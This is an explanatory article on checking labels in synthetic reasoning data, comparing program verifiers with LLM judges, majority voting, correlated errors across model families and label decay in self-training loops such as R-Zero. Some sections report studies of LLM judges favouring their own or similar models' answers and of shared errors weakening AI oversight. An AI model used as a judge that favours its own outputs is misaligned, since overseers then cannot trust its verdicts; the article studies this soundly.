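# Deterministic verifiers versus LLM judgement for labelling synthetic reasoning data

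## What is a label in synthetic reasoning data, and who can check it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers train such models mostly on questions whose answers a person or machine can check, such as mathematics problems, programming tasks and logic puzzles. People wrote the early collections, but human authors are slow and expensive. Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* that most large sets of mathematical questions and answers now consist mainly of items that language models generated.

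An item in a synthetic reasoning dataset usually has a question, a label and one or more traces. The label is the answer recorded as correct, and a trace is the written reasoning that leads to an answer. The model that writes the question is the setter, and the model that tries to answer it is the solver; often one model does both. A newly generated question has no answer key, unlike a textbook exercise, which comes with an answer that its author worked out and many students have since tested. The label for a new question therefore has to be produced as well, and it can be wrong.

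Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) made an early and much-copied attempt at this kind of data in *Self-Instruct*. They started a pool with 175 handwritten seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. At every step they drew eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two generated earlier by the model, and prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to continue the list. GPT-3 then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction. They added an instruction to the pool only if its wording differed enough from everything already there. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, and they fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output.

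One author then checked 200 of the instructions by hand, with one example for each. Of these, 92% described a valid task and 79% had an input that fitted the instruction, but only 58% had a correct output. All three were right in 54% of cases. GPT-3 was much better at setting tasks than at doing them. The automatic filters had removed near-duplicates, texts that were too long or too short, and examples in which one input led to different outputs, but they had not tested whether an output was correct.

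Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on a measure of word overlap with reference answers. Wang and colleagues argue that most of the faulty examples still had the right format or were partly right. That is a fair defence when the model is simply learning to follow instructions, but a weaker one for reasoning data, where the final number is either right or wrong. The errors also hurt performance. When the researchers had a stronger model rewrite the outputs, leaving the instructions and inputs unchanged, the fine-tuned model did 10% better with human raters, although better style may explain part of that gain.

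### From a question to a training signal

*VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current pipeline with more stages. The pipeline is behind a 3-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Sina Weibo, which scores 94.3 on AIME 2026, an American competition exam. An invented problem makes the stages easier to follow. A tank holds 60 litres of water and a pump removes 8 litres a minute. After how many minutes is the tank empty? The answer is 60/8, or 7.5.

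Xu and colleagues start from seed questions like this one, using only those with a credible answer or worked solution or, for programming, reliable tests. A model then rewrites each seed, combining concepts or changing the constraints and what is asked for. Suppose the setter changes "empty" to "half empty". The seed's answer no longer applies, because the pump now has to remove only 30 litres, which takes 3.75 minutes. To get a new label, the team samples several answers from strong teacher models and records the most frequent one. This majority vote produces a pseudo-label, a label based on models' outputs with no outside check.

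Next the teachers write several solution traces for each question. Language models screen the questions for missing information and faulty logic. A last filter uses answer matching, code execution and voting by language models to drop traces with a wrong final answer, code that fails when it runs, or plainly invalid steps. The trustworthy answers at the start of the pipeline belong to the seed questions, so for a rewritten mathematics question, a "wrong final answer" can only mean one that differs from the answer the teachers gave most often.

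Some pipelines use the same model to write the data and grade it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write the reasoning and final answers for most of a Japanese model's fine-tuning data. The same gpt-oss-120b then rated each response on a five-point scale for accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality. A high accuracy rating is weak evidence that an answer is correct, because a model grading its own work tends to misjudge the same items it answered wrongly (correlated errors).

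The surviving data is used in one of two kinds of training. Imitation training, or supervised fine-tuning, presents a question with a finished trace and adjusts the model's parameters to make it more likely to produce that trace, piece by piece. The label is used beforehand to filter the traces, and a trace is included if it ends on the recorded answer. STaR, an older method included in the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), starts with questions that have known final answers but no reasoning, and has the model write the reasoning.

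The alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe. Here the model under training is the solver. It produces its own responses during training, and each response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label or passes a check, and 0 if not. A widely used way of turning these rewards into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The solver answers the same question G times, and response number i, with reward r_i, receives the advantage

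$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the solver answers the half-empty question eight times, giving 3.75 six times and 7.5 twice. With the correct label, 3.75, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If the label is mistakenly 7.5, each of the six correct responses gets about −0.58 and each of the two wrong ones about +1.73, so the wrong answer gets the stronger push per response because it is rarer.

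A label that no response matches does less direct damage. All eight rewards are then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in reward checking, notes that groups with identical rewards are common even when the checker is right.

Developers often combine the two kinds of training. DeepSeek-R1, which made RLVR popular, went through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. It was then fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, including the best of its own reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

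### Why a response and its label can disagree

When a response to the tank question doesn't match the label, the solver may have made a mistake, but the mismatch can also have other causes, which need different fixes.

The question may be ill-posed. If the setter forgets to state the tank's capacity, "after how many minutes is the tank half empty?" has no answer, so no label for it can be correct. Shen and colleagues call a question valid if it is solvable and its conditions are clear and consistent. They check for stray instructions or answers in the text, language errors, impossible conditions (such as a negative area), contradictory conditions, and missing conditions. Experts annotated 2,147 model-written mathematics questions and found 848 of them flawed, most often because of contradictions. The researchers had deliberately selected suspicious questions for annotation, so the proportion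 in this sample doesn't reflect the natural error rate. They put the flawed share below 30% in the raw output of general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.

A label can also be wrong when the question is sound. For example, the record might show 7.5 because whoever supplied the label overlooked the word "half". *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,000 answers to valid questions from three models of different sizes, and human annotators found 610 of them incorrect. Of these, 317 were errors of logic, 232 were errors of calculation, and the rest were errors of expression. The 7.5 is an error of logic, because the division is correct but answers the seed question instead of the one in the record.

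In the remaining case, the question and label are both fine, but the comparator makes an error. A comparator is the rule or model that decides whether a response matches a known label. If the label is 3.75, for example, it may reject "15/4", or "3.75" followed by a full stop. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four comparators for mathematics on rewrites that were equal to the right answer by construction, so every rejection was an error. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. In the default configuration of one widely used library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Two configurations of that library disagreed on half of the pairs.

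The mismatch alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. An ill-posed question has to be removed, a wrong label replaced, and a faulty comparator reprogrammed. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat wrong reference answers and checker errors as separate sources of training faults. They also report that wrong references are not limited to synthetic data and affect about 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded reasoning steps.

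### Matching a label and checking that it is true

The word "verifiable" in RLVR is ambiguous. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a rule compares the model's output with an answer or a set of tests that came with the task. The rule verifies only that the output agrees with that answer or passes those tests. The grading rule for mathematics in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is typical. It takes the final answer out of its box, parses it with the algebra library SymPy, rounds where necessary, and tests whether it equals the recorded answer, without using the question. If the recorded answer to the half-empty problem is 7.5, a correctly working rule passes every 7.5 and fails every 3.75.

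Checking whether a label is true requires going back to the question, which a program can also do. For the tank, it could take a proposed time t and test whether 60 − 8t equals 30, without needing a stored answer. *ReSyn* (2026) describes training on pairs of questions and checking programs, using the program's result as the reward. This suits puzzles with many valid solutions, because comparison with a single recorded answer would mark the others wrong.

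Programs of both sorts are deterministic verifiers because they always return the same verdict on the same input. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) defines such a verifier as a function that takes the task, the model's output and any values extracted from that output, and returns 1 or 0. The hard part is giving the program input in a form it can execute. A code interpreter needs tests to run, a proof checker needs a formal statement and a formal proof, and the tank program needs someone to turn the sentence about the pump into an equation. If that person makes a translation error and writes 60 − 8t = 0, the program still runs properly but answers a different question.

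A deterministic verifier can still be wrong. One of Xin's four comparators accepts answers within one part in ten thousand of the right answer, to allow for rounding. As a result, it rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, but wrongly accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more. Because the error is consistent, an auditor can find it, state exactly where it begins, and correct it.

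An LLM judge is a language model asked whether an answer, or a question with its answer, is correct. It is appealing because it needs only text. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka write that judges are flexible but can be inconsistent and too easily influenced by what looks plausible, while executable verifiers are reliable where they apply but are narrow and take a lot of work to design for each task. Yang and colleagues observe that deterministic verification is not available for creative writing or open-ended questions.

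LLM judgement covers two rather different tasks. A judge that is given the label compares the answer with it, and may do well at recognising "three minutes and forty-five seconds" as 3.75. Without the label, the judge has to decide whether 3.75 is correct, which in effect means solving the problem. Removing the randomness from its sampling would make its verdicts more repeatable, but no more independent of the setter's and solver's assumptions.

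Many pipelines use a program and a judge together. *ReverseMath* (2026) hides a value in a problem and asks for it, so the label is known by construction. In the tank example, the new question would give the pump's rate and the 3.75 minutes and ask for the capacity, which has to be 60. The new text may be ambiguous or give the hidden value away, so a language model tries the question first. It returns an answer, a warning that the question has no unique answer, or a warning that the text reveals the hidden value. If it returns an answer, a program compares that answer with the hidden value. The method therefore still relies on a model to judge whether the question is valid, though not to supply the label.

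### How clean the accepted labels are

A filter's effect on a data set comes down to a short formula. Let p be the share of candidate labels that are correct before any check, a the rate at which the check accepts correct candidates, and b the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Label precision, the share of accepted labels that are correct, is then

$$\text{label precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)\,b}$$

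If p = 0.6, close to the 58% of correct outputs in Self-Instruct, and a = 0.95, then 600 of 1,000 candidates are correct and the check accepts 570 of them. If b = 0.2, it also accepts 80 of the 400 wrong candidates, and precision is 570 out of 650, about 88%. If b = 0.5, it accepts 200 of the wrong ones, and precision falls to 570 out of 770, about 74%. The laxer check has the higher yield (77% of candidates against 65%), so a team that looked only at the size of its data set would prefer the worse filter.

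The check affects precision only through the ratio of a, the rate at which it accepts correct labels, to b, the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. When the two are equal, the check, however strict it looks, discards data but leaves precision at p, the share of labels that were correct before checking. Filters for length and repetition, like those in Self-Instruct, probably have nearly equal rates. The simplest argument for exact checking is that when b is zero, every accepted label is correct whatever the value of a, and false rejections only reduce yield.

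*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory of training on filtered synthetic labels on the same two acceptance rates. Wrong labels outnumber right ones among those accepted once the share of wrong candidates exceeds 1/(1 + b/a), which is about 83% and 66% for the two checks above. In the paper's idealised setting, with two possible labels and unlimited data, a model trained on the accepted labels switches from perfectly right to perfectly wrong at that threshold. Such a sharp switch is unlikely in practice because a reasoning question has many possible wrong answers.

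They also tested whether a model's own confidence could serve as the check. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task where a program can always produce the true values. The model's ordinary answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of the matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate to which it gave the highest probability was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model's confidence did not reliably identify the accurate answers.

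The formula treats b as a single number, which can overstate how reliable a judge is. A judge might catch nearly every arithmetic error in the tank problem and still accept 7.5 because, like the solvers, it overlooks the word "half". If 7.5 is also the solvers' most common wrong answer, then b is far higher on the wrong answers in the data being labelled than on the mixed errors in a test set, and the 88% estimate is too high.

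## Why do errors survive when one model family writes both question and answer?

The easiest way to check a new question's label is to get a second answer and keep the item if the two answers agree. The second answer may come from the setter, another sample of the same solver, or a different model. Agreement is strong evidence that the label is right if the two sources tend to make different mistakes. But models in one family learned from largely the same text and went through similar later training, so if the setter overlooks the word "half" in the tank problem, the solver may well overlook it too, and the wrong label passes.

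### What agreement is worth

Suppose solvers A and B each answer 70% of questions correctly, and each question has ten possible wrong answers. If the solvers err independently and their errors are spread evenly over the ten wrong answers, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions. Both are wrong on 9%, but they pick the same wrong answer one time in ten, or on 0.9% of all questions. They therefore agree on 49.9% of questions, and about 98% (49/49.9) of the answers they agree on are correct.

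Now suppose B's overall accuracy is still 70%, but B errs on 70% of the items that A gets wrong and repeats A's wrong answer in 60% of those cases. Both are now wrong on 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of items, and they give the same wrong answer on 12.6%. B's other errors, 9% of items, fall where A is right, so both are right on 61%. Agreement rises to 73.6% of items, but only 61/73.6, about 83%, of the agreed labels are correct.

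Changing one assumption at a time shows where the damage comes from:

| Where B errs | Same wrong answer when both err | Items agreed | Agreed labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of A | 10% | 50% | 98% |
| On 70% of A's errors | 10% | 63% | 97% |
| Independently of A | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| On 70% of A's errors | 60% | 74% | 83% |

Two solvers can fail on the same questions without doing much harm, because they usually give different answers and the item drops out. It is much worse when they give the same wrong answer. In the precision formula, B now accepts 87% of A's correct answers instead of 70%, but its false acceptance rate has risen from 3% to 42%. Testing each solver separately wouldn't reveal the problem, since both still score 70%. Finding it requires comparing their mistakes on questions with known answers.

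### What a majority vote removes

A majority vote applies the same test to many samples from one model. It works well against random slips, such as a dropped digit, because they tend to produce different wrong answers. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes the extreme case, where an answer that appears in only 20% of samples can still win if the other 80% all differ from one another.

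Majority voting doesn't correct a mistake the model makes habitually. Suppose the model gives only two different answers to a question. If each sample is right with probability 0.6, a vote over 101 samples is right about 98% of the time. If that probability is 0.4, the vote is right only about 2% of the time, far worse than a single sample. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove the general result using the law of large numbers. As samples accumulate, the observed frequencies approach the model's true answer probabilities, so the vote settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. Accuracy over a set of questions then levels off at the share of questions whose most common answer is correct.

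They measured that ceiling on published sampling logs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers 77% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, correctly with a single sample. Voting raises this to at most 87%, although with 10,000 samples the correct answer appears at least once for nearly every question. On the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, voting raises the accuracy of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, from about 27% to 45%. Accuracy reaches that level by about 64 samples, although the correct answer appears among the model's 256 samples for 88% of the problems. Voting does still help, since more than half of the smaller model's successful votes came on problems where most samples were wrong but their wrong answers differed.

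Keeping only the labels on which a model's samples strongly agree can still leave many errors. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested majority voting on the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples each from two small models. Voting made a correct answer less likely than a single sample did on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, even though average accuracy rose slightly. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, the winning answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both models are weak at this test, where guessing scores 25%, so the figures are a poor guide to how a strong model's agreement behaves. They do show that a high vote share must be calibrated against known answers before it can indicate how likely a label is to be correct.

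Reasoning models are stronger, but their wrong answers are also more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning, using the same parameters. In all ten comparisons across five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to coincide with reasoning on. On MATH-500, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 30% to 49% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The pattern held among questions that were difficult in both modes. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions with fewer than half the samples correct, from 37% to 14%, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy. A dataset labelled by a reasoning model should have fewer wrong labels, but disagreement between samples will expose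 a smaller share of those that remain.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, studied when a wrong majority vote can be corrected. They gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models and took a majority vote over 16 responses, which was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect selector could not have corrected most of the errors. They then asked the same model for eight more responses and replaced the voted answer if enough of them agreed on a different answer. Requiring five or six to agree changed very little, and requiring seven or eight changed nothing.

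The result was different when the researchers had the same model write eight programs and ran them. Requiring six to agree corrected about 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no correct votes wrong. The gain is modest, and the experiment doesn't show that running the code caused it. But the same model had cast the wrong votes and written the programs, so at least some of the errors in its written reasoning did not carry over into its code.

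### How often different models share a wrong answer

The 60% in the worked example is close to what researchers find between separate models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 models on one from the company Hugging Face, using only questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% for random choice. Replacing 60% with 42% in the worked example raises the precision of agreed labels from 83% to 87%.

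On Helm, sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement on errors, while making both models one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added about 7 points and a shared architecture about 8, compared with 5 for higher accuracy. Models with different brand names can also be connected. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

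Raw agreement is awkward to compare across models, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to correct for this. It compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

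Observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that the two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. For questions with k options, expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}$$

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. A value of 0 means no more agreement than independence would produce, and 1 means complete agreement. In the worked example, with 11 options, expected agreement is 0.499. The independent solvers have a CAPA of 0, and the correlated pair has (0.736 − 0.499)/(1 − 0.499), or about 0.47.

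Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, where the correct options are known, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Goel and colleagues found that every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after they controlled for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The link was weaker for the larger Qwen and Llama judges than for the small ones.

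One study sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is a correlation across existing models and doesn't explain why it happens, but it suggests that models from competing laboratories may not be independent checkers.

### A model as the checker of its own answers

The second model can judge the proposed answer instead of answering the question afresh. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to factual knowledge. It defines verifier gain as label precision minus the solver's accuracy. If 60% of the solver's answers are correct, and 88% of those the judge accepts are correct, the gain is 28 points.

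Models gained least from checking their own answers, somewhat more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of other families. Better solvers did not improve their own answers more. They accepted wrong answers from themselves and their own family more often, but wrong answers from other families slightly less often. Reasoning training strengthened both effects in the Qwen models.

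Part of the explanation may be that reasoning models check their work as they go, so by the time they finish an answer they have already caught the errors they can catch. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' outputs for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of the Qwen3 outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek ones, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. They also measured how similar two models' solutions were in wording and content. Greater similarity went with more false acceptance and, across families, with smaller gains.

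Two features of the design could skew the gap between families in opposite directions. The "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on its own model's reasoning, so some pairs counted as unrelated are closely related, which probably makes outside checking look less useful than it is. But Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the strongest families tested, so when they checked other families, they were mostly checking weaker solvers, whose many errors leave more room for improvement.

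A model might also accept its own wrong answer because it favours its own output. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that models could recognise their own summaries and tended to prefer them, and Liu and colleagues called this tendency narcissistic. But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures how far a judge's scores for its own answers exceed separate "gold" judgements of their quality.

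*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested why judges overrate their own bad answers. It measured how often a judge voted for its own wrong or inferior answer over a better one, then substituted an equally bad answer from another model and measured again. A judge biased towards itself should vote for its own answer more often than for the substitute. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, votes for the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 30% of the time, but for the substitutes even more often. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Qwen2.5 models of up to 3 billion parameters showed no favouritism after this control, but the 32-billion version still favoured its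 own answers by about 12 percentage points.

This result is still a concern for labelling, because a judge that can't solve a question tends to accept a wrong answer to it, whoever wrote it. Hiding the author's name would not help with that. Studies also disagree on whether hiding authorship reduces self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know whose work they were scoring, and that marking a choice as the judge's own raised its score. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and hiding or revealing identity made little difference. The first study used a task with no correct answers, and the second compared judges' rankings with one another, so both are better evidence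 about judges' preferences than about whether judges can recognise a correct answer.

### How much independence does another family buy?

If relatives share mistakes, the natural remedy is a judge from elsewhere, or a panel of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine judges from seven families, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli summarised the panel with a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ̄, they carry about as much information as

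$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

independent judges. With nine judges and a measured correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. However many similar judges join, the figure can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On 319 of 1,000 items all nine judges gave the same verdict, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct, where independent judges of the same quality would have reached 99.99%. The panel's 72.0% accuracy was practically the same as the 71.8% of its best member.

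Shared difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 14% with a finer grouping of the items. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" are different readings of an ambiguous sentence. This should happen less often with mathematics problems that have a definite answer.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, repeated the exercise with newer models. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test of judges. Their average accuracy was 92%, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies added essentially no independence on this test. Across all the frontier models tested, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, against 0.40 for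 pairs of Google's Gemini models.

The true figures may be lower, because a wrong label in the test counts as an error for every judge that gets the item right. Suppose 4% of the test's labels are wrong, and two judges each make genuine mistakes on another 4% of items, independently of each other. Both would score about 92%, and their measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors had little effect, but they tested much weaker judges, whose own mistakes would obscure the effect. The same problem weakens the evidence from Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues that shared errors rise with accuracy, although wrong labels can't explain why a model accepts so many of its own wrong answers.

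Taken at face value, the correlation of 0.56 means that a second frontier judge would help, but most of the errors a single judge makes would stay in the data. If two judges were each 92% accurate on a two-way choice and their errors were independent, they would be right on 99% of the items where they agree. With the correlation, they would be right on 95%.

Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges were much more independent of small open-weight judges than of each other, with a correlation of only 0.07. This independence is of limited use because the small judges were only about 66% accurate. When a small judge and a frontier judge agreed, their verdict would be correct about 95% of the time, the same as for two frontier judges, but they would agree on only 65% of items instead of 94%. The small judge's mistakes differ from the frontier judge's mainly because it makes so many. In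 the actual test, a panel of six frontier and five small judges provided as much information as 3.8 independent judges and was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok was right 93.3% of the time.

Whether checking by an outside family becomes less useful as models improve depends on how strong the checker is relative to the solver. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models make better outside checkers, but largely when the solvers are weaker than the checker. Hossain and colleagues compared models of similar strength and found that they shared many of their remaining errors. A team labelling data from a small model can use a much stronger checker from another family, but a laboratory labelling data from its newest model can only use checkers of similar strength.

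Combining the original model with a better outside model may work no better than using the outside model alone. Ma and Zhang replaced one model's majority vote with a second model's answer when enough of the second model's eight responses agreed on a different answer. A stronger second model often improved a weaker model's results, correcting up to 9 answers per 100 cases, but none of the six pairings clearly beat the stronger model alone. When the weakest model was the base, the combination did worse at every agreement threshold than a simple vote over the second model's eight responses. These pairings had to answer every question, whereas a dataset builder can discard items on which two models disagree. This removes the errors the models don't share, but it leaves the shared ones and makes the dataset smaller.

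## What happens to label accuracy when the loop is repeated?

A wrong label in a one-off dataset affects training only once. Some training methods instead run in a loop, where a model writes questions, votes on the answers, trains on the result, and then labels the next batch with its updated parameters. Errors the model learns from wrong labels can then produce more wrong labels. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a loop like this from a single base model, with no outside questions or answers, and measured how many of its labels were correct in each round.

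They begin by making two copies of the base model, one to act as setter and the other as solver. The setter trains first. It writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it ten times, and the share of answers that match the most frequent one, p̂, determines the setter's reward:

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when three or seven do, and 0 when all ten do. Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for near-duplicate questions from this reward. After five updates, the setter writes 8,000 new questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label. The setter's instructions also ask for a final answer to each question, but that answer isn't used for the label. Huang and colleagues keep a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label. They then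 train the solver on these labels for 15 updates with GRPO. The next round starts with the updated setter and solver.

### A filter that keeps the doubtful labels

This filter discards every question on which eight or more answers agree, but a vote is most likely to be right on those questions. If there are only two competing answers, a ten-sample vote is right more than 99% of the time when each sample has a 0.9 probability of being right, but only about 62% of the time (counting a tie as half) when that probability is 0.55. The filter removes most questions where the probability is 0.9 and keeps most where it is 0.55.

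This makes sense for training, because a solver learns nothing under GRPO when all its responses earn the same reward. Huang and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that sets a lower limit on how much a solver still has to learn from a question. The limit is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of earning the reward, so it is highest at p = 0.5. But the result holds whatever the reward measures, so the solver has just as much to learn from a question with a wrong label, and training on that question teaches it the wrong answer.

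Huang and colleagues also describe the filter as quality control, because very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or its label unreliable. That argument supports the lower limit of three matches, but not the upper limit of seven. When they removed the filter, the average score of their 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1 to 47.4 in mathematics and from 31.2 to 26.7 in general reasoning. Because this removed both limits at once, the test can't show whether discarding the labels with the highest agreement helped.

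### How fast the labels get worse

Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared their labels with answers from GPT-4o, which they treated as always right. The labels were 79% accurate in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. In a second measurement, which used Google's Gemini as the reference, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 42.2% over four rounds. If Gemini is right, most of the labels the solver trained on in the fourth round were wrong.

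In another test, a single model both wrote the questions and answered them. Its labels were 63.4% accurate in the first round and about 33% accurate in the third and fourth. Its mathematics score peaked after the first round, while the two-model version improved until the third. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. That would fit the evidence that models are worst at catching their own errors, but training one model for two jobs may also make it worse at both. The models in the two-model version aren't very independent either, since they start out as identical copies.

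Other groups have found similar declines. *VisPlay* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied R-Zero's method to questions about images, and label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. *AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used one model as setter, solver and reviewer for five rounds. The model answered each question 16 times, and a question qualified if its answers were roughly as varied as an even split among two to seven different answers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of the majority vote fell from 70.0% to 35.06%.

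Gao and colleagues add a check to that vote before assigning a label. They tell the model that each of the two most frequent answers in turn is probably wrong, and have it solve the question again each time. If both new attempts reach the same answer, that answer becomes the label; otherwise they drop the question. If the two leading answers to the half-empty tank problem are 7.5 and the correct 3.75, the model has to answer 3.75 both when told that 7.5 is probably wrong and when told that 3.75 is. The accuracy of labels that passed this check still fell to 50.9%, but it was higher than the vote's in every round. Some of that advantage may come from dropping the unresolved questions.

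| Source of the labels | Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, two models | GPT-4o | 79.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues, two models | Gemini | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% | – |
| Huang and colleagues, one shared model | Gemini | 63.4% | 46.6% | 32.6% | 33.8% | – |
| He and colleagues, images | ChatGLM-Flash | 72.0% | 65.0% | 61.0% | – | – |
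| Gao and colleagues, majority vote | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 62.3% | 44.5% | 43.3% | 35.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, correction check | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 75.0% | 64.5% | 61.0% | 50.9% |

Every figure in the table relies on another language model as the reference, because questions that a model has just invented have no answer key. The choice of reference model matters a good deal. For the third round of R-Zero with the 4-billion-parameter model, label accuracy is 63% when judged by GPT-4o and 49% when judged by Gemini. Different samples of questions may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. A reference model can reject correct labels, and it can also accept wrong ones when it makes the same mistakes as the solver.

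The downward trend is more certain than any single figure. Gemini, the reference model, presumably makes more mistakes as the questions get harder, which could explain part of the decline. Suppose it was right on 95% of the first round's questions but only 80% of the fourth's, that its errors were independent of the solver's, and that the two never agreed on a wrong answer. True label accuracy would then have been 71.0/0.95, or about 75%, in the first round and 42.2/0.80, or about 53%, in the fourth. Even under these generous assumptions, label accuracy fell by more than 20 points.

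### Harder questions, and worse ones

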